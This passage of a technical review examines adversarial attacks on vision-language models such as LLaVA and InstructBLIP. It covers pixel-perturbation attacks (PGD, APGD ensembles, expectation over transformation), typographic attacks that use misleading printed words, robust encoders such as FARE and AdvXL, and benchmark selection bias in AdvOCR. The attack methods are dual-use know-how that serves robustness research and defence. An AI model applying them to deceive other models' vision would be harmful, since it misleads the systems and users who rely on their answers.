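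| Test (PGD on VQAv2) | Yes/no, raw | Yes/no, corrected | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, Vicuna-7B, QAVA | 78% | 54% | 62% | 33% |
| VQAv2, FlanT5-XL, QAVA | 61% | 13% | 48% | 29% |
| VizWiz, QAVA | 72% | 28% | 28% | 24% |
| VizWiz, known question | 78% | 43% | 29% | 22% |

Yes/no questions rank first in every row by the raw measure, but after the correction they rank first, second or last, depending on the model and the attack. So the close match between yes/no and number questions on VizWiz is a coincidence of that one test and doesn't show that the two kinds are equally robust in general.

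### When guessing does not score 50%

The correction assumes that guessing scores 50% on these yes/no questions. If guessing scored 40%, yes/no retention on VizWiz under QAVA would be 46%, and if it scored 60%, retention would be slightly below zero.

Guessing could score above 50% if one answer is more common than the other, because a model could always give that answer. The scoring rule can also raise the guessing score, as it did in the first version of VQA. The answers in VQAv2 are better balanced, but if guessing scored 65% there, the corrected retention for Vicuna-7B would drop from 54% to 30%.

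The level could also be lower, because a model given a badly damaged image may stop answering "yes" or "no". When Zhang and colleagues ran QAVA with the CW attack on InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL, yes/no accuracy fell from 91.31% to 18.41%. An attacker who doesn't know the question cannot target the wrong answer, so random guessing should still have scored about 50%. The most plausible explanation is that the model often gave some other reply, which the scorer marked wrong. Subtracting 50 points for guessing makes no sense when a model is not guessing between the two answers.

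Running the questions without the image would give the actual floor for each answer type. This includes number questions, where a chance level of zero is too low for some counts. If a model scored 25% on the VQAv2 number questions without the image, Vicuna-7B's retention there would be 41% rather than 62%.

*Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) uses a related check, keeping only questions that a model answers differently with and without the image. This changes the accuracy floor. If the model answered a yes/no question correctly with the image, its answer without the image must have been wrong, so an attack that makes it give its no-image answer would reduce accuracy on such questions to zero, not 50%.

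### What counts as a number

The number column groups questions by the form of their answer, not by task, so it doesn't measure counting alone. It includes "How many bicycles are there?" but also questions about the time on a clock, the price of a loaf or the number on a bus, which mostly require reading. A small blur that turns an 8 into a 3 can make a model misread a price without affecting its count of three bicycles.

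Counts are also easier to guess than numbers such as a bus number, since "2" is a good guess for a count. Suppose that 70% of the number questions ask for a count. A score of 43 could then mean that the model gets 43% right on both kinds, or that it gets 60% right on counting and about 4% on the rest. The published average doesn't show which is true. The mix of questions may also differ between VQAv2 and VizWiz, whose clean number scores are 69.68 and 28.10 respectively.

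Keeping only questions that begin with "how many" would remove most of the reading questions, but small counts would still be easy to guess. Benchmarks designed for counting allow more control over the range of answers.

### Later attacks without the question

Later studies divide their results in other ways, so they can't confirm the pattern across yes/no, number and other answers. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reproduces an attack meant to make a model give one chosen reply to any prompt. It reports the attack's success separately for general questions, questions specific to the image, classification and captioning.

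The patch attack of Mei and colleagues disturbs the vision encoder's patch vectors without using a question. They compared it with attacks aimed at known questions, testing on OK-VQA, a dataset that also requires outside knowledge. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.9% on clean images. Its score fell to 14.6% when APGD targeted the OK-VQA questions themselves, but only to 41.7% when APGD targeted VQAv2 questions, so an attack can lose much of its effect even between two sets of questions about photographs. The patch attack lowered the score to 21.9%.

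A follow-up, *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), moves the patch vectors towards the average encoding of a group of very different photographs, as well as away from their original values. It also concentrates on the patches that receive the most attention inside the encoder. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, the attack reduced TextVQA accuracy from 37.1% to 5.1% and VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5% to 32.5%.

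The VQAv2 score hardly depended on the budget: it was 33.9% at 2/255 and 31.9% at 8/255. Most of the remaining correct answers probably don't require the image, since Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scored even higher. *PA-Attack* gives the example of a model that is asked about the colour of a zebra and can say "black and white" however badly the attack has damaged the image. The attack did less harm to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, even at 8/255, where it reduced accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, from 73.3% to 57.0%.

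An attacker can also target particular questions without knowing their exact wording. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that BLIP-2 would refuse questions about private details, such as a person's age, but still answer general ones. They optimised each image on a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the general ones, then tested it on all of them. At 16/255, BLIP-2 replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and gave nearly the same answer as before to 92.4% of the general ones.

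QAVA deliberately computes its attack without knowing the question the model will be asked. The effect was much weaker on models that the attacker had not used to compute the image. On LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% of the answers to private questions changed.

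## Attack strength and the cost to text reading: robust vision encoders, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who knows the question can do far more damage than one who doesn't, if the search for a harmful image is thorough. In June 2026 Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with its standard CLIP encoder in two ways, both at 8/255. The weaker attack left 26.34% accuracy on VQAv2 and 6.52% on TextVQA, so the model seemed much more robust on general questions than on questions about text. The stronger attack reduced both scores to zero. The apparent difference between the tasks arose because the weaker attack missed harmful images that the stronger one found.

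The same study replaced CLIP with encoders trained to resist attacks. A difference between the tasks then returned, partly because most of these encoders made LLaVA worse at reading text even in clean images.

### Two searches within one budget

The weaker attack, single APGD, runs 100 iterations against one human answer to each question. It uses half precision (16 bits per number), which saves time and memory but can round very small gradients to zero.

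The stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble, follows the staged procedure of Schlarmann and colleagues, which works against several accepted answers. Only the images on which the half-precision rounds fail go on to an attack at single precision (32 bits), which takes more compute. Malik and colleagues used 500 randomly chosen images per dataset, so sampling error alone could shift a score by about four points.

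They also ran both attacks at three budgets on a version of LLaVA with a fully fine-tuned language model. Without an attack, this model scored 75.66% on VQAv2 and 44.08% on TextVQA.

| Test of LLaVA with CLIP | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, single APGD | 34.72 | 34.80 | 33.82 |
| VQAv2, APGD-Ensemble | 4.28 | 0.52 | 0 |
| TextVQA, single APGD | 9.80 | 8.66 | 6.96 |
| TextVQA, APGD-Ensemble | 0 | 0 | 0 |

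A budget of 8/255 allows every change that 2/255 allows and many more, so a good search should lower the score further with the larger budget, unless the score is already zero. Under single APGD, the VQAv2 score stayed near 34% at all three budgets. A score that stays so far above zero as the budget grows suggests that the search has stalled, and readers can spot this in a results table without knowing how the attack works.

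### How a weak attack separates tasks

The scoring rule is one likely reason for the gap. Single APGD makes one human answer less probable, but the scorer accepts several. In the earlier three-bicycle example, an attack on "3" that changes the model's answer to "4" still leaves it with 0.67 of a point. The ensemble can then attack "4" as well. On TextVQA a near miss usually earns nothing, so an attack on a single answer should succeed more often.

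Guessing is another likely reason. An attack may hide what the image shows but leave the model's language prior intact. That prior helps little on TextVQA, but it was enough for the question-only model of Goyal and colleagues to score 43.01% on VQAv2. To push VQAv2 scores towards zero, the attacker must also move the model away from its correct guesses, which takes a better search.

Both explanations fit the scores, but Malik and colleagues tested neither. They could have sorted the answers that stayed correct under attack by how many alternatives the scorer accepted, or by whether the model gave the same answer without the image.

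The attack was strong enough to reduce both scores to zero, so the tasks may still differ in how fragile they are. To rank them for LLaVA with CLIP, researchers would need to run the strong attack at budgets below 2/255, where some correct answers survive on both.

### When weak attacks flatter a defence

Weak attacks can also make a robust encoder look worse than an undefended one. Malik and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 (AT), an encoder trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled by object. Under single APGD at 8/255, LLaVA scored 25.66% on VQAv2 with this encoder and 26.34% with undefended CLIP. Under the ensemble, it scored 13.18% with ViT-B/16 (AT) and 0 with CLIP.

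The opposite error makes a poor defence look useful. Earlier work, which relied on single APGD, had reported that undefended models become more robust when the prompt is changed, for example to warn that someone may have tampered with the image. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble, the gains were only marginal.

A defence can look almost perfect when it is tested on attack images transferred from another model. LLaVA with FARE, a more robust version of CLIP, scored 66.72% on clean VQAv2 images and 66.26% on attack images computed on standard CLIP at 8/255. It scored 22.64% when the attack images were computed on FARE itself.

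The effect also appears outside question answering. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked ALBEF, an older model, on matching photographs with captions. At 2/255, PGD succeeded in 3.38% of cases, so testing with PGD alone would have made ALBEF seem almost impossible to attack. APGD succeeded in 14.68%, and a version of APGD that ignored function words such as "the" and "of" succeeded in 65.88%. Tian and colleagues designed this version to get around their own defence, but these figures are for the model without any defence.

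The number of iterations matters especially for targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA with standard CLIP output a chosen sentence every time, even with perturbations limited to 2/255, by running APGD for 10,000 iterations. The attack was much less successful with 500.

### Training an encoder on attacked images

The encoders in these tests became robust through adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues had described for image classifiers. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right output anyway:

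minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates in a few steps. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to keep computing new attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) put the extra computation at five to ten times that of normal training.

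Early defences kept this cost down by taking a finished CLIP and training it a little further on ImageNet. One of them, TeCoA, taught the encoder to match attacked photographs with their ImageNet labels. This can distort the vectors for everything outside those labels, and LLaVA's language model relies on the old vectors. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, therefore uses no labels. Its loss for an image x is

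L = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training. The attacker moves the new encoder's output as far as possible from what the original gave for the clean image, and training pulls it back. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would match the old one on clean training images and ignore every attack within the budget. FARE needed two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP, and developers can put the result into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

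Sim-CLIP also keeps the new vectors close to the original ones. AdPO trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject those on attacked images. According to Malik and colleagues, it improves on FARE, but both still have about the same limited robustness under the ensemble. They attribute this to keeping the vectors close to CLIP's originals, which all these methods do so that the encoder still works with existing models.

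The later approach gives up that tie. Wang and colleagues trained a robust encoder from scratch on about a billion captioned web images. The attacker changed each image so that it seemed to match the wrong caption, and the encoder learned to pick the right one. Training used 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 by 224, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336 with the attack budget doubled to 8/255. This took about a week on a large cluster of specialised chips. LLaVA then needed training to use the new encoder.

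Malik and colleagues used four encoders with this kind of pretraining. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H had only the adversarial training on images with captions, while AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had a further round on ImageNet. Before training LLaVA, the researchers fitted a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and checked whether the mapped vectors still matched the right class names under a mild attack. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did much better than encoders trained only on ImageNet, and the order was the same in the full tests.

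They concluded that training on images with captions matters more than scale alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of scale, because ViT-B/16 (AT), their example of training without captions, is also smaller and saw far less data.

### The cost on clean images

The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on clean images with each encoder, and the relative loss compared with standard CLIP. The last column counts only the part of the VQAv2 score above 43.01%, the score of the question-only model.

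| Encoder | TextVQA | Loss | VQAv2 | Loss | Loss above 43.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.86 | – | 75.46 | – | – |
| FARE | 31.00 | 28% | 67.10 | 11% | 26% |
| Sim-CLIP | 24.86 | 42% | 65.08 | 14% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 9.80 | 77% | 57.90 | 23% | 54% |
| AdvXL-H | 20.96 | 51% | 65.78 | 13% | 30% |
| AdvXL-G | 22.64 | 47% | 67.50 | 11% | 25% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 38.98 | 9% | 72.38 | 4% | 9% |

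Every robust encoder lowered raw scores for text reading at least twice as much as those for general questions. Schlarmann and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024. FARE lowered LLaVA's TextVQA score by 26% and its VQAv2 score by 8%. In OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, the losses were 22% and 5%.

Part of the contrast arises because models can answer some VQAv2 questions from the language prior alone, however poor the encoder is. When the score achievable by guessing is subtracted, FARE lowers accuracy almost as much on general questions (26%) as on reading (28%), and the two losses are equal for AdvXLCLIP-L. For ViT-B/16 (AT), AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, accuracy still falls far more on reading. The correction is rough because it takes the guessing score from an older model and assumes that TextVQA answers cannot be guessed.

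VizWiz scores on clean images can understate how much a robust encoder loses. LLaVA scored 43.65% with FARE and 43.55% with CLIP, and Wang and colleagues found slightly higher scores with TeCoA and FARE than with CLIP. An encoder that picks up less detail may gain points on VizWiz by making the model call more questions unanswerable.

Robust training can also make a model more sensitive to ordinary image damage. Between the mildest and most severe contrast reductions that Malik and colleagues applied to VQAv2 images, LLaVA's score fell by 13% with CLIP, 31% with FARE and 37% with AdvXLCLIP-L. With JPEG compression, the score fell more with CLIP (10%) than with FARE (2%), and it rose very slightly with AdvXLCLIP-L. They did not run these tests on TextVQA.

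### Why reading may suffer more

The most obvious explanation for the loss in text reading is that reading depends on fine detail. Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small changes in pixel values, and a blurred or distant letter may differ from its neighbour by little more than that. A result from Schlarmann and colleagues fits this explanation. With the same training images and resolution, FARE trained at 2/255 lowered LLaVA's TextVQA score by 14%, and FARE trained at 4/255 lowered it by 26%. But the loss on VQAv2 also doubled, from 4% to 8%, so training against larger perturbations lowered scores more generally, not just on text reading. None of these studies compared large letters with small ones or sharp print with faint print, which would test the explanation directly.

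Image resolution affects how well a model reads text even without an attack, so Malik and colleagues retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 by 336 pixels to match their standard CLIP. The original FARE had used 224 by 224. FARE's relative loss on TextVQA was 26% in the original tests and 28% at the higher resolution, so a resolution mismatch is unlikely to have caused it. A mismatch could still contribute to the losses of the encoders they did not retrain.

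The training data are the best supported cause of the loss in text reading. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are in the same family and size class and differ mainly in AdvXL-H's extra round of training on ImageNet. LLaVA scored 42.26% on TextVQA with AdvXLCLIP-H and 20.96% with AdvXL-H. On OK-VQA, where text matters less, the scores were 54.92% and 51.16%. The extra round seems to have halved the ability to read and left most other knowledge in place. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to make the encoder preserve the shapes of letters, whereas web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture.

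Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that earlier defences overfit to ImageNet because its images are too uniform. In their tests, FARE lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6% on ImageNet and by 18% on a set of car models. LLaVA scored 45.1% on TextVQA with their encoder, which was not trained on ImageNet, and 46.1% with standard CLIP at the same resolution. However, their encoder is larger than CLIP, and the extra capacity may have made up for some loss.

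So a model can become robust without losing much reading ability, at least on clean images. A remedy that takes fewer resources would be to give LLaVA two encoders, standard CLIP for reading and a robust one for safety. When Malik and colleagues tried this with CLIP and AdvXL-G, the clean TextVQA score rose from 24.34% with AdvXL-G alone to 46.22% with both. Under single APGD at 8/255, however, the pair scored 6.54%, compared with 12.64% for AdvXL-G alone, because the attacker only had to disturb CLIP.

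### Reading and general questions under the strong attack

The next table gives scores under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 and the share of clean accuracy that remained.

| Encoder | TextVQA | Kept | VQAv2 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FARE | 5.66 | 18% | 19.12 | 28% |
| Sim-CLIP | 4.74 | 19% | 21.76 | 33% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 1.20 | 12% | 13.18 | 23% |
| AdvXL-H | 8.12 | 39% | 30.32 | 46% |
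| AdvXL-G | 9.42 | 42% | 32.36 | 48% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 16.44 | 42% | 37.60 | 52% |

With AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA fell from 38.98% to 16.44% on TextVQA and from 72.38% to 37.60% on VQAv2. The absolute drop was larger on VQAv2 (34.78 points, against 22.54), but the relative drop was larger on TextVQA (58%, against 48%), as it was with every other robust encoder. Wang and colleagues also found a larger relative drop on TextVQA with a similar attack. Their most robust version of LLaVA kept 59% of its TextVQA score and 75% of its VQAv2 score at 8/255.

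A language prior could still explain this order. A robust encoder limits how far an attacker can push the model, so the model may keep some good guesses on VQAv2 that it could not make on TextVQA. Subtracting the question-only score doesn't solve this problem, because the attacked VQAv2 score of 37.60% is already below the question-only score of 43.01%. That would imply that the image no longer contributed anything, which is hard to believe of a model that still described attacked photographs fairly well (CIDEr 53.14 on COCO). An attacker who knows the answer can also push accuracy below the guessing level, as happened with CLIP.

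The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of task in these figures. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scores nearly three times as high as FARE on TextVQA and nearly twice as high on VQAv2. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP and FARE, so the improvement doesn't come from a larger encoder. Its lead over FARE on attacked TextVQA comes partly from reading text more accurately without an attack and partly from keeping a larger share of that accuracy under attack.

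Adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA added a little robustness. Malik and colleagues attacked the images during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions, and updated only the connecting layer and the language model. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised accuracy under attack from 16.44% to 18.36% on TextVQA and from 37.60% to 42.78% on VQAv2. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 points on TextVQA and 5 on VQAv2.

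The same training failed with standard CLIP. Average clean accuracy over four question sets dropped from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the attack ensemble still reduced accuracy to about zero. Wang and colleagues had seen the same collapse a year earlier. The two groups disagree about whether to update the encoder. Wang and colleagues kept updating it at a low learning rate and reported gains, while Malik and colleagues found that updating it made LLaVA less robust to the ensemble.

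### Object questions on clean images

Malik and colleagues also ran POPE, the yes/no test for objects, but only on clean images. LLaVA's mean F1 score was 86.35 with CLIP, 77.06 with FARE and 74.33 with Sim-CLIP. With AdvXLCLIP-L it was 83.42 before adversarial instruction tuning and 84.80 after, the latter being the highest score among the robust models. These scores measure how robust training affects performance on clean images, so they don't show how often the models hallucinate under attack.

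A lower F1 score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so the F1 score and accuracy together determine how often a model says "yes" to present and to absent objects. Malik and colleagues report both measures for several encoders, which give the approximate rates below.

| Encoder | F1 | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
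|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.35 | 87.12 | 81% | 6% |
| FARE | 77.06 | 80.23 | 66% | 6% |
| AdvXL-G | 82.44 | 83.16 | 79% | 13% |

LLaVA hallucinated objects no more often with FARE than with CLIP. Its F1 score on POPE fell because it missed a third of the objects present. Of the two robust encoders, AdvXL-G gave the higher F1 score, but LLaVA hallucinated objects about twice as often with it. Schlarmann et al. and Wang et al. both interpret lower F1 scores on POPE as more hallucination, but FARE lowered the score without increasing hallucination.

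### Adding noise before the model answers

Robust encoders take a lot of training, so Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs none. They left standard CLIP in place and added random noise to every image just before LLaVA received it. The noise raised scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and scores on clean images stayed largely intact.

Measurements inside the encoder suggest that this happens because noise disrupts computed perturbations, which depend on thousands of small changes acting together. As the noise increased, the vectors of attacked images moved much further than those of clean images, and back towards the clean ones. The cosine similarity between an attacked image's vectors and those of its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With AdvXLCLIP-L after adversarial instruction tuning, the similarity was about 0.95 with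 or without noise, so there was little damage for noise to undo.

An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it. The usual method, expectation over transformation, averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image:

maximise (1/K) Σₖ L(x + δ + ηₖ, p, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where each ηₖ is a fresh sample of noise. The resulting change δ has to work on average, whatever noise the defender happens to draw. Malik and colleagues built this into the ensemble, with a noise range that covered the one in use, and the defence still helped substantially. The result depends on how well the attacker can estimate the average, because too few copies give an unreliable gradient and therefore a weak attack.

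They acknowledge that the protection does not extend to fully adaptive attackers, who know the whole defence and design their attack around it. They recommend noise only against an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user will do to the image before the model receives it.

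## Misleading words in the image: typographic attacks and hard text

Noise and compression can disrupt a computed perturbation, but a printed word usually stays legible after both. A typographic attack, such as the "pharmacy" card on the bakery door, requires no access to the model's weights or gradients. A person can ignore the card, but a model that can read may use it as evidence of what the shop sells.

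### How a printed word changes an answer

CLIP learned from captions that often repeat words in the picture, so it tends to match a photograph of a cat with "dog" written across it to captions about dogs. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, found that CLIP chose the wrong caption for such a picture when the only options were "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat". It chose correctly when some options also described the writing, such as a cat with the word "dog" on it.

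Across 500 photographs, the longer options raised accuracy by 30% for a small version of CLIP and 58% for a large one. The encoder had evidently captured both the animal and the word, and the short options forced a choice between them. The longer options give the model some help, because writing them requires knowing which word is in the picture.

The vectors that LLaVA's language model receives likewise carry information about both the object and the letters, so its answer can follow either. It is less clear what the encoder extracts from the letters. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) question the common view that encoders blend a word's meaning into the image vectors. Encoders might instead respond mainly to the word's visual texture. To separate meaning from texture, Wang and Ma compare synonyms that look different with words that look alike but differ in meaning.

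### Losses by task in TypoD

Cheng and colleagues built the TypoD dataset to measure typographic attacks on four tasks. Every question is multiple choice, and the model outputs the letter of an option.

For object recognition, the text printed on each ImageNet photograph is the name of a random wrong category. The attribute questions ask for the colour of an object, and the printed text is a wrong colour. For counting ("enumeration"), it is a wrong number. The commonsense questions come from A-OKVQA, which requires knowledge of the world, and the printed text is one of the wrong options. The table shows accuracy on the smaller version of the dataset, which has 1,570 images.

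| Task | LLaVA-1.5, clean | Attacked | Drop | InstructBLIP, clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 97.8 | 35.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 66.4 | 31.4 |
| Colour of an object | 89.5 | 59.5 | 30.0 | 86.8 | 59.5 | 27.3 |
| Counting | 74.4 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 84.2 | 58.4 | 25.8 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 88.3 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 83.3 | 59.4 | 23.9 |

On the smaller set, object recognition dropped the most in both models. On the larger set, with 5,000 images per task, LLaVA's drops came in the same order, but InstructBLIP's drop on counting grew from 25.8 to 46.3 points. Counting went from one of InstructBLIP's more robust tasks to its least robust. The larger set probably takes its counting images from a different source, so the ranking may depend as much on the choice of images as on the task.

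The colour of the lettering matters too. Cheng and colleagues tried 23 colours and chose white for the final dataset. White was among the most damaging colours for object recognition but among the least damaging for counting. In those trials, LLaVA counted correctly on 38.7% of images with white numbers and 24.2% with black ones. A fair comparison of tasks would use the most damaging lettering for each, and counting would then look considerably weaker than it does in the table.

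Chance correction is also less reliable here than for damaged images. A model that can no longer interpret a damaged image guesses among the options, but a wrong option printed in the image makes the model more likely to choose that option. A model that always chose the printed option would score zero, however many options there were.

### Prompts that reduced the loss

Cheng and colleagues then changed only the prompt. LLaVA's average drop over the four tasks was 42.3 points with the plain instruction to answer with a letter. The drop shrank to 31.6 points with an instruction to focus on visual aspects such as colours and shapes, and to 19.7 when LLaVA also had to describe the image in detail before answering. It shrank further to 18.2 with a second, closer description, and to 13.9 with the added words "unaffected by typographic texts".

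The description probably helps because it becomes part of the text the model answers from. Once LLaVA has written that the picture shows a cat, the printed "dog" is no longer the only relevant word. The next table gives the results for the last and longest prompt.

| Task (LLaVA-1.5, longest prompt) | Clean | Attacked | Drop | Drop with plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 98.2 | 86.9 | 11.3 | 62.2 |
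| Colour of an object | 96.3 | 90.7 | 5.6 | 30.0 |
| Counting | 91.6 | 72.9 | 18.7 | 34.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 81.9 | 61.9 | 20.0 | 42.6 |

Part of this improvement has little to do with the attack. Clean accuracy on counting rose by 17 points, so LLaVA counted better after describing the picture. On commonsense reasoning, clean accuracy fell by about 6 points, which makes the drop under attack look smaller than if it were measured from the original clean accuracy. The printed words also stayed the same throughout, but an attacker who expected the longer prompt might write a whole sentence or a false description.

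### Whether better readers are more vulnerable

A model must be able to read a word to be misled by its meaning, and the effect of letter size in TypoD fits this. The table shows accuracy on object recognition, where both models scored 97.8% without added text.

| Letter size | 3 px | 6 px | 9 px | 12 px | 15 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 97.6 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 72.8 | 62.2 |

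Words in 6-pixel letters reduced LLaVA's accuracy by more than a third but hardly affected InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP probably could not read them, since its encoder takes smaller images than LLaVA's. Asking both models to transcribe the words would have tested this explanation. If it is right, much of InstructBLIP's apparent robustness comes from its inability to read small text.

Above that threshold, better reading does not consistently make a model more vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 with two language models and the same type of vision encoder. The average drop was 32.8 points with the 13B language model and 16.3 with the 34B one, so the language model strongly affects whether the printed word misleads the system. They conclude that more powerful models are harder to mislead, but size can't be the whole explanation, because MiniGPT4-v2 lost only 5.5 points with a 7B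 language model.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 22 models and three tasks: classification, visual question answering, and segmentation, in which the model marks the part of an image that a phrase describes. They printed misleading text on the usual test images for each task. For classification, they also used RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached.

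Models built on SigLIP2, a newer encoder that also learned from images and captions, did best overall. Versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel attacks, including FARE, generally did worse than standard CLIP, and scored only 31.6% on RTA-100. Adversarial training prepares an encoder for changes of a few units per pixel value, and a printed word changes pixels by far more. FARE had also made LLaVA worse at reading clean text, so in this case poorer reading went with greater vulnerability.

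The comparison has two weaknesses. The audit has no matching clean score for RTA-100, so a low result there may partly reflect poorer object recognition. For question answering, Jia and colleagues had to pair SigLIP2 with a large language model and CLIP with an older and much smaller network, so the encoder may not explain all of the difference. Even among the BLIP-2 models, those with a FLAN-T5 language model withstood printed text better than those with OPT.

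A more direct test measures reading and resistance in the same encoder. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, trained a version of SigLIP2 that receives the instruction along with the image. Unlike an ordinary encoder, it can therefore produce vectors that represent the fruit in a picture when the user asks about fruit, and the label on the fruit when the user asks about text. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with questions and answers written by a Gemini model, about 16.4 million combinations in all.

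Both tests used photographs of one ImageNet category with the name of another printed on them. When the task was to name the printed word, accuracy was 10.48% with the original encoder and 38.99% with the instructed one. When the task was to name the object, accuracy was 48.31% with the original encoder and 51.48% with the instructed one, which was told to ignore text. Reading accuracy nearly quadrupled and resistance to the misleading word also improved slightly, so the two need not trade off.

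However, the result comes from a single encoder, and the gain in resistance is small. Mao and colleagues also do not report clean accuracy alongside the attacked scores. The original encoder's 10.48% does not measure how well it can read, because it had no instruction to attend to the writing. Together with the results above, the experiment suggests that reading makes the attack possible, but that a model can resist if it uses the question to decide whether the writing is relevant.

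### Three meanings of "OCR robustness"

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in an image into characters. Researchers use "OCR robustness" for three abilities that need different tests.

| Ability | Example in the bakery photograph | Correct behaviour | What can raise the score without better reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attacked text | Faint computed noise over the opening hours | Give the hours | A weak search, or a guess at likely words |
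| Ignoring irrelevant text | A card reading "pharmacy" on the door | Say that the shop is a bakery | Failure to read the card |
| Reading hard text | Opening hours in tiny or overlapping letters | Give the hours | Easier items |

The pixel attacks on TextVQA belong in the first row and TypoD in the second. A model that reads no text would fail the tests in the first and third rows but easily pass those in the second, so an average over all three would be hard to interpret.

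Some questions require a model to read one piece of text and ignore another. Cheng and colleagues also tested images printed with a simple sum and a random wrong number. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 43.9% to 18.6% as the text size increased from 3 to 9 pixels. Telling the model to ignore all text would not help, because the question is itself text in the image.

### AdvOCR and selection by failure

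In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed AdvOCR, a set of 100 questions that test the reading of hard text, with difficulties such as hidden words, fine detail and unusual Chinese characters. They started with 1,241 images from manually reviewed failures and well-known examples on the internet, then removed those that both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 read correctly, leaving about 200. They picked representative cases from these, added synthetic images with the same patterns, and worded the questions so that GPT-5 would answer wrongly or hesitate.

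This makes the set hard, but it also lowers the scores of the two models used as filters. Suppose two models each misread 100 of 1,000 images, and a researcher keeps only the 100 that the first model misread. On a repeat of the test, the first model scores zero. The second scores 90% if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, although the two models read equally well. In practice, errors overlap and answers vary between attempts, so the gap is smaller, but it still favours the model that was not used for selection.

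AdvOCR's rule is milder than this example if an image had to pass only one of the two filters to stay in the dataset. Xu and colleagues write that they removed images "sequentially", which leaves some doubt about how they applied the rule. The wording of the questions put GPT-5 at a further disadvantage. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt.

| Model | Part in building the set | Real images | Synthetic images | All |
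|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Filter; questions worded against it | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Filter | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 24% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-plus | None | 38% | 10% | 24% |
| VACoT-3B | None | 62% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, and the 72B Qwen model was barely ahead of versions a tenth of its size or less. The filtering would be expected to produce both patterns, so GPT-5's lower score is no reason to think that GPT-4.1 reads better. With 100 questions, a five-point difference could also be due to chance. Models that weren't used in the filtering may also score lower if they are related to one that was, because models from the same family tend to make similar mistakes.

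VACoT-3B, the model that Xu and colleagues introduce, can crop, shrink, enlarge, rotate or denoise an image before it answers. Its lead over the other models is partly due to its training, which included adversarial images from real use and synthetic images with hidden text. It is therefore safer to judge the effect of image processing by comparing each model's scores with and without it. VACoT-3B scored 22% when Xu and colleagues told it not to use these operations, and 55% when it could. Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 15% to 25% when it received a processed version of the image. Five attempts without the processed image had left it at 15%, so retrying alone does not explain the improvement.

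Robustness tests often use images chosen because a model failed on them. ImageNet-A, which Jia and colleagues also used, contains photographs that ResNet-50, an older image classifier, consistently got wrong. Researchers can use such a set to find weaknesses and test remedies, but not to measure how often a model fails on ordinary images or to rank the models used to select the images against other models.

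### Hard text from a fixed recipe

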